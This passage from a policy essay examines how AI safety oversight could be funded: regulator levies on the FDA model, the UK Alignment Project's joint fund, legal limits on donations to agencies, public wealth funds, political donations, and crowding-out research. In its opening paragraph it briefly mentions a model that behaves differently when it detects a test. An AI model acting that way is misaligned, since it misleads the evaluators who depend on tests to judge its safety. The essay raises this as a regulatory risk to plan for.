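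Drug companies accept fees partly because they can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, and every month of delay costs them money. AI developers don't generally need approval before a release, so they have less reason to welcome a levy. If a legislature did require approval, developers would probably press for deadlines, as drug companies have. A 30-day limit might be reasonable for an ordinary model, but it could force a rushed decision on one that seems to behave differently when it detects a test.

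The FDA's tobacco fees may be a better model. They fund the tobacco programme's whole $688 million budget and, unlike the drug fees, don't expire every five years. A permanent levy with a rate fixed by law would give AI companies fewer chances to bargain, though they could still lobby to lower the rate. It would also be harder to correct if the legislature set it badly.

Early signs of failure would include published goals that are all about speed and private meetings between the regulator and developers before each change in the regulator's budget or priorities. These would not prove capture, but they would appear long before a bad decision caused an accident.

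### Gifts and the Alignment Project

The best example of a joint fund in AI safety is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute leads. It pays for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. The project started in July 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million when it announced its first 60 grants, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

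The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists the contributors:

- **Public bodies:** the British, Canadian and Australian AI institutes, UK Research and Innovation, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency
- **Companies:** OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services
- **Charities, research organisations and investors:** Schmidt Sciences, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Halcyon Futures, the Safe AI Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy

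OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the £27 million, about a fifth. Most of the other funders haven't published separate figures, so it isn't clear how much of the total is public money.

More than 800 applicants sought grants, mostly of between £50,000 and £1 million. The institute's researchers shortlisted 101 and helped them improve their proposals. A separate panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decisions. The researcher who had helped an applicant couldn't sit on the panel, which reduced the risk of favouritism. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's money didn't influence the selection process and only increased the number of projects the fund could support.

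That is a good arrangement for a company's gift, because OpenAI paid for research without choosing the researchers. But the rules left funders some room for influence. The UK AI Security Institute told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that certain funders might add their own scoring, and that any limits on publication would depend on the project and the source of the money. A funder could use either provision to avoid research it disliked, though there is no public sign that any did.

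The fund has probably achieved something useful, since it paid for work in fields such as economics and mathematics that AI companies might neglect, though it is too early to judge the results. The institute promised to open a second round in the summer of 2026, but now says on its website that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year. It still expects to offer other academic grants.

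Private donors can work on a much larger scale. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, which is more than four times the Alignment Project's total funding. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. A donor can therefore strengthen the field while making it harder for a government to keep its experts. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) warn the institute against overstretching its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder.

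Gifts also don't change an agency's legal powers. In September 2026 the White House asked AI companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies finished their reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute got its access back after 17 days.

### Legal limits on gifts to agencies

An 1849 law requires American officials to put money they receive for the government, including donations, into the Treasury, and their agency normally needs permission from Congress to use it. This stops an agency from escaping Congress's control by finding a rich supporter.

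Congress has made exceptions for many agencies. The Commerce Department, which contains the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, may accept gifts that help its work, so a foundation could probably pay for some of the centre's computers or research. The department could still refuse, and would have good reason to if the donor's money came from a company whose models the centre tests. British departments have more freedom to accept gifts, though under Treasury guidance they should keep a register of what they receive.

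A joint fund can avoid some of these limits because donors don't have to pay the government. In the Alignment Project, funders could make agreements directly with the universities and charities that did the research, and Renaissance Philanthropy helped administer OpenAI's grant. A joint fund suits research better than enforcement. If a foundation paid the salaries of the officials who investigate OpenAI, both OpenAI and its critics could reasonably ask whether the foundation had influenced the case.

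Donors can reduce that risk by giving money for a fixed number of years and having no say over staff or cases. The warning signs are gifts the agency doesn't announce, conditions it won't publish, and a core team whose salaries depend on one donor renewing its gift. Free model credits, such as those for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab, need the same scrutiny because an agency may come to rely on the company that supplies them.

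### Taxes and shares for the public

A government could also take part of the AI fortunes and decide for itself how to spend the money. In April 2026, OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a version of this, a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. The paper left the hardest part, working out where the fund's money would come from, to governments and AI companies.

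Sam Altman's 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything* made a more exact proposal. Companies above a certain size would give shares worth 2.5 percent of their market value every year to a fund for all American adults. At Anthropic's value of about $1.5 trillion, that would be $37.5 billion of stock in the first year. After two years the public would own about 5 percent of the company, roughly as much as Anthropic has put in its own Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic couldn't decide how to use the public's shares.

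A health workers' union in California proposed taxing the owners instead, with a one-time tax of 5 percent on the wealth of the state's billionaires. The proposal was intended for the November 2026 ballot and would mainly pay for health care. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, and critics warned that rich people would leave and that founders might owe tax on shares they couldn't easily sell. A transfer of shares avoids the second problem because the company pays in stock, but it reduces every existing shareholder's percentage ownership.

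None of these proposals would automatically pay for AI safety. If a public fund held a 5 percent stake in Anthropic worth $75 billion and spent 4 percent of that each year, it would have $3 billion a year to spend. A tenth of this would be $300 million, more than the combined budgets of the public AI bodies listed earlier. But voters might prefer to receive all $3 billion as cash or to spend it on hospitals, and they would be entitled to do so.

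A more serious objection is that a government with a large holding would profit when AI shares rose. Suppose its regulator was considering stopping a model and expected Anthropic's shares to fall by 10 percent as a result. The public fund would stand to lose $7.5 billion, and a finance minister might consider that loss before the danger. A testing charity that keeps a developer's stock has the same conflict of interest, but a government also makes the rules.

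Norway limits a similar conflict by investing its oil fund only in other countries. An American fund couldn't copy this while holding shares in American AI companies, but it could gradually sell those shares and buy a wide range of other assets. A law could also separate the fund's managers from the regulator. It would be a clear warning that the separation had failed if ministers started to mention the value of the public's shares when they discussed safety rules.

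Ordinary taxes create a weaker version of the same conflict, since a more profitable company pays more tax. They are still the simplest choice if a legislature wants AI companies to pay for many public needs. A levy is better for funding a regulator, because lawmakers can see what the levy costs and what it pays for.

### Donations that seek state action

The methods above mostly need a government that is willing to act, but donors can also try to create that willingness. Anthropic gave its $40 million to the campaign group Public First Action in two equal parts, in February and July 2026. The company wants governments to enforce safe practices with fines and, eventually, to be able to slow or block a model that poses a serious risk of catastrophe, and it supports tighter controls on exports of advanced chips (Anthropic, 2026).

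Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had supplied less than 40 percent of that total, because its second gift came three weeks later. The group is tied to three super PACs (Axios, 2026), which are political committees that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

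On the other side, the billionaire-backed super PAC Leading the Future supports lighter regulation. It planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). That headline is a little misleading, because Anthropic's terms forbid using its money to influence any candidate's election. The restriction may matter less than it seems to, because if Anthropic pays for Public First Action's policy work, other donors' money can go to campaigns.

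Transformer judged after the midterms that the industry's groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups had done well. The pro-safety groups' spending could bring a large return on a small sum, since a single law can bind every developer for years. But Transformer also found that AI decided few votes outside some local races. Democrats won by wide margins for other reasons, and some candidates the pro-safety groups supported would have won anyway.

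Political donations give a company more influence than an ordinary voter has, but not the authority to set the level of risk, because elected lawmakers still decide what becomes law. Anthropic may sincerely want strict rules and also benefit from them, for example if smaller competitors find them harder to follow or if export controls hold back Chinese rivals. A good test is whether Public First Action supports a measure that would hurt Anthropic in particular. If it campaigned for audits but stayed silent on a levy that Anthropic opposed, donors should suspect that the company's money had shaped the group's choices.

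Most of the new wealth can't be used in this way. American charities may not support candidates, and the law limits how much they can lobby. A donor who puts all their shares in a charitable fund therefore gives up one of the more direct ways to get the state involved, though they can still pay for research that helps lawmakers write a bill.

### Whether private money delays the state

Plentiful donations might give governments an excuse to spend less, an effect economists call crowding out. The FDA's budget looks like an example. Between 2021 and 2026, fees for its human drugs programme rose by 39 percent, while the money from taxpayers fell from $689 million to $685 million, and by more after inflation. The administration asked for only $632 million for 2027.

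Congress tried to prevent this by letting the FDA collect drug fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of public money on drug reviews. In fiscal year 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the agency spent $399 million, so Congress could have cut public funding for the reviews by more than a quarter without breaking the rule. A higher minimum would protect the budget better, but if Congress provided less than that, the FDA would lose the fees as well as the public money.

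Most research on crowding out is about whether government money reduces private giving, not the reverse. *Government Support and Charitable Donations* (2017), a meta-analysis by De Wit and Bekkers, found that an extra dollar from the government reduced donations by an average of 64 cents in laboratory experiments, but was associated with an average increase of 6 cents in studies of real giving. The difference suggests that people behave differently when they know exactly what the government has paid.

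In *Crowding Out and Crowding In of Private Donations and Government Grants* (2014), Heutel used the tax returns of American nonprofits to test whether government grants affect private donations and whether donations affect grants. Grants seemed to attract donations, perhaps because donors took a grant as a sign that a charity was good. The estimates also suggested that donations reduced grants, but that result could have been due to chance.

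Research on foreign aid bears more directly on the choice between funding an agency and funding groups outside it. Lu and colleagues found in *Public financing of health in developing countries* (2010) that each dollar of health aid to a government was associated with a cut of between 43 cents and $1.14 in the government's own health spending. Aid to nongovernmental groups was associated with an increase. Batniji and Bendavid disputed the first finding in 2012 because it depended heavily on a few unusual figures. If that finding is right, a donor who wants governments to spend more should be careful about giving money directly to a ministry.

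These studies settle little about AI safety because they mostly measure small changes in funding for established services, while public budgets for AI safety are new and can change suddenly after an accident. They also measure only spending, not legislation. If a government responded to a large donation by keeping its budget the same but postponing a bill for three years, a study of spending would find no crowding out.

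What donors pay for probably matters more than how much they give. A private testing laboratory that relies on developers' consent could delay a law if ministers treated it as a substitute for a regulator. Training auditors for the checks that Illinois will require from 2028 should instead make an existing law easier to enforce.

Donors can also ask for a public commitment in return. Andrew Carnegie usually paid for a library building only if the town provided the land and promised the library annual funding equal to a tenth of his gift. On similar terms, a donor could offer $100 million for a public testing laboratory if the legislature agreed to give it $10 million a year and a legal right to test models. Some towns later broke their promises to Carnegie, and a legislature could do the same. But the donor could withhold the money until the legislature had passed the law giving the laboratory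 its right to test.
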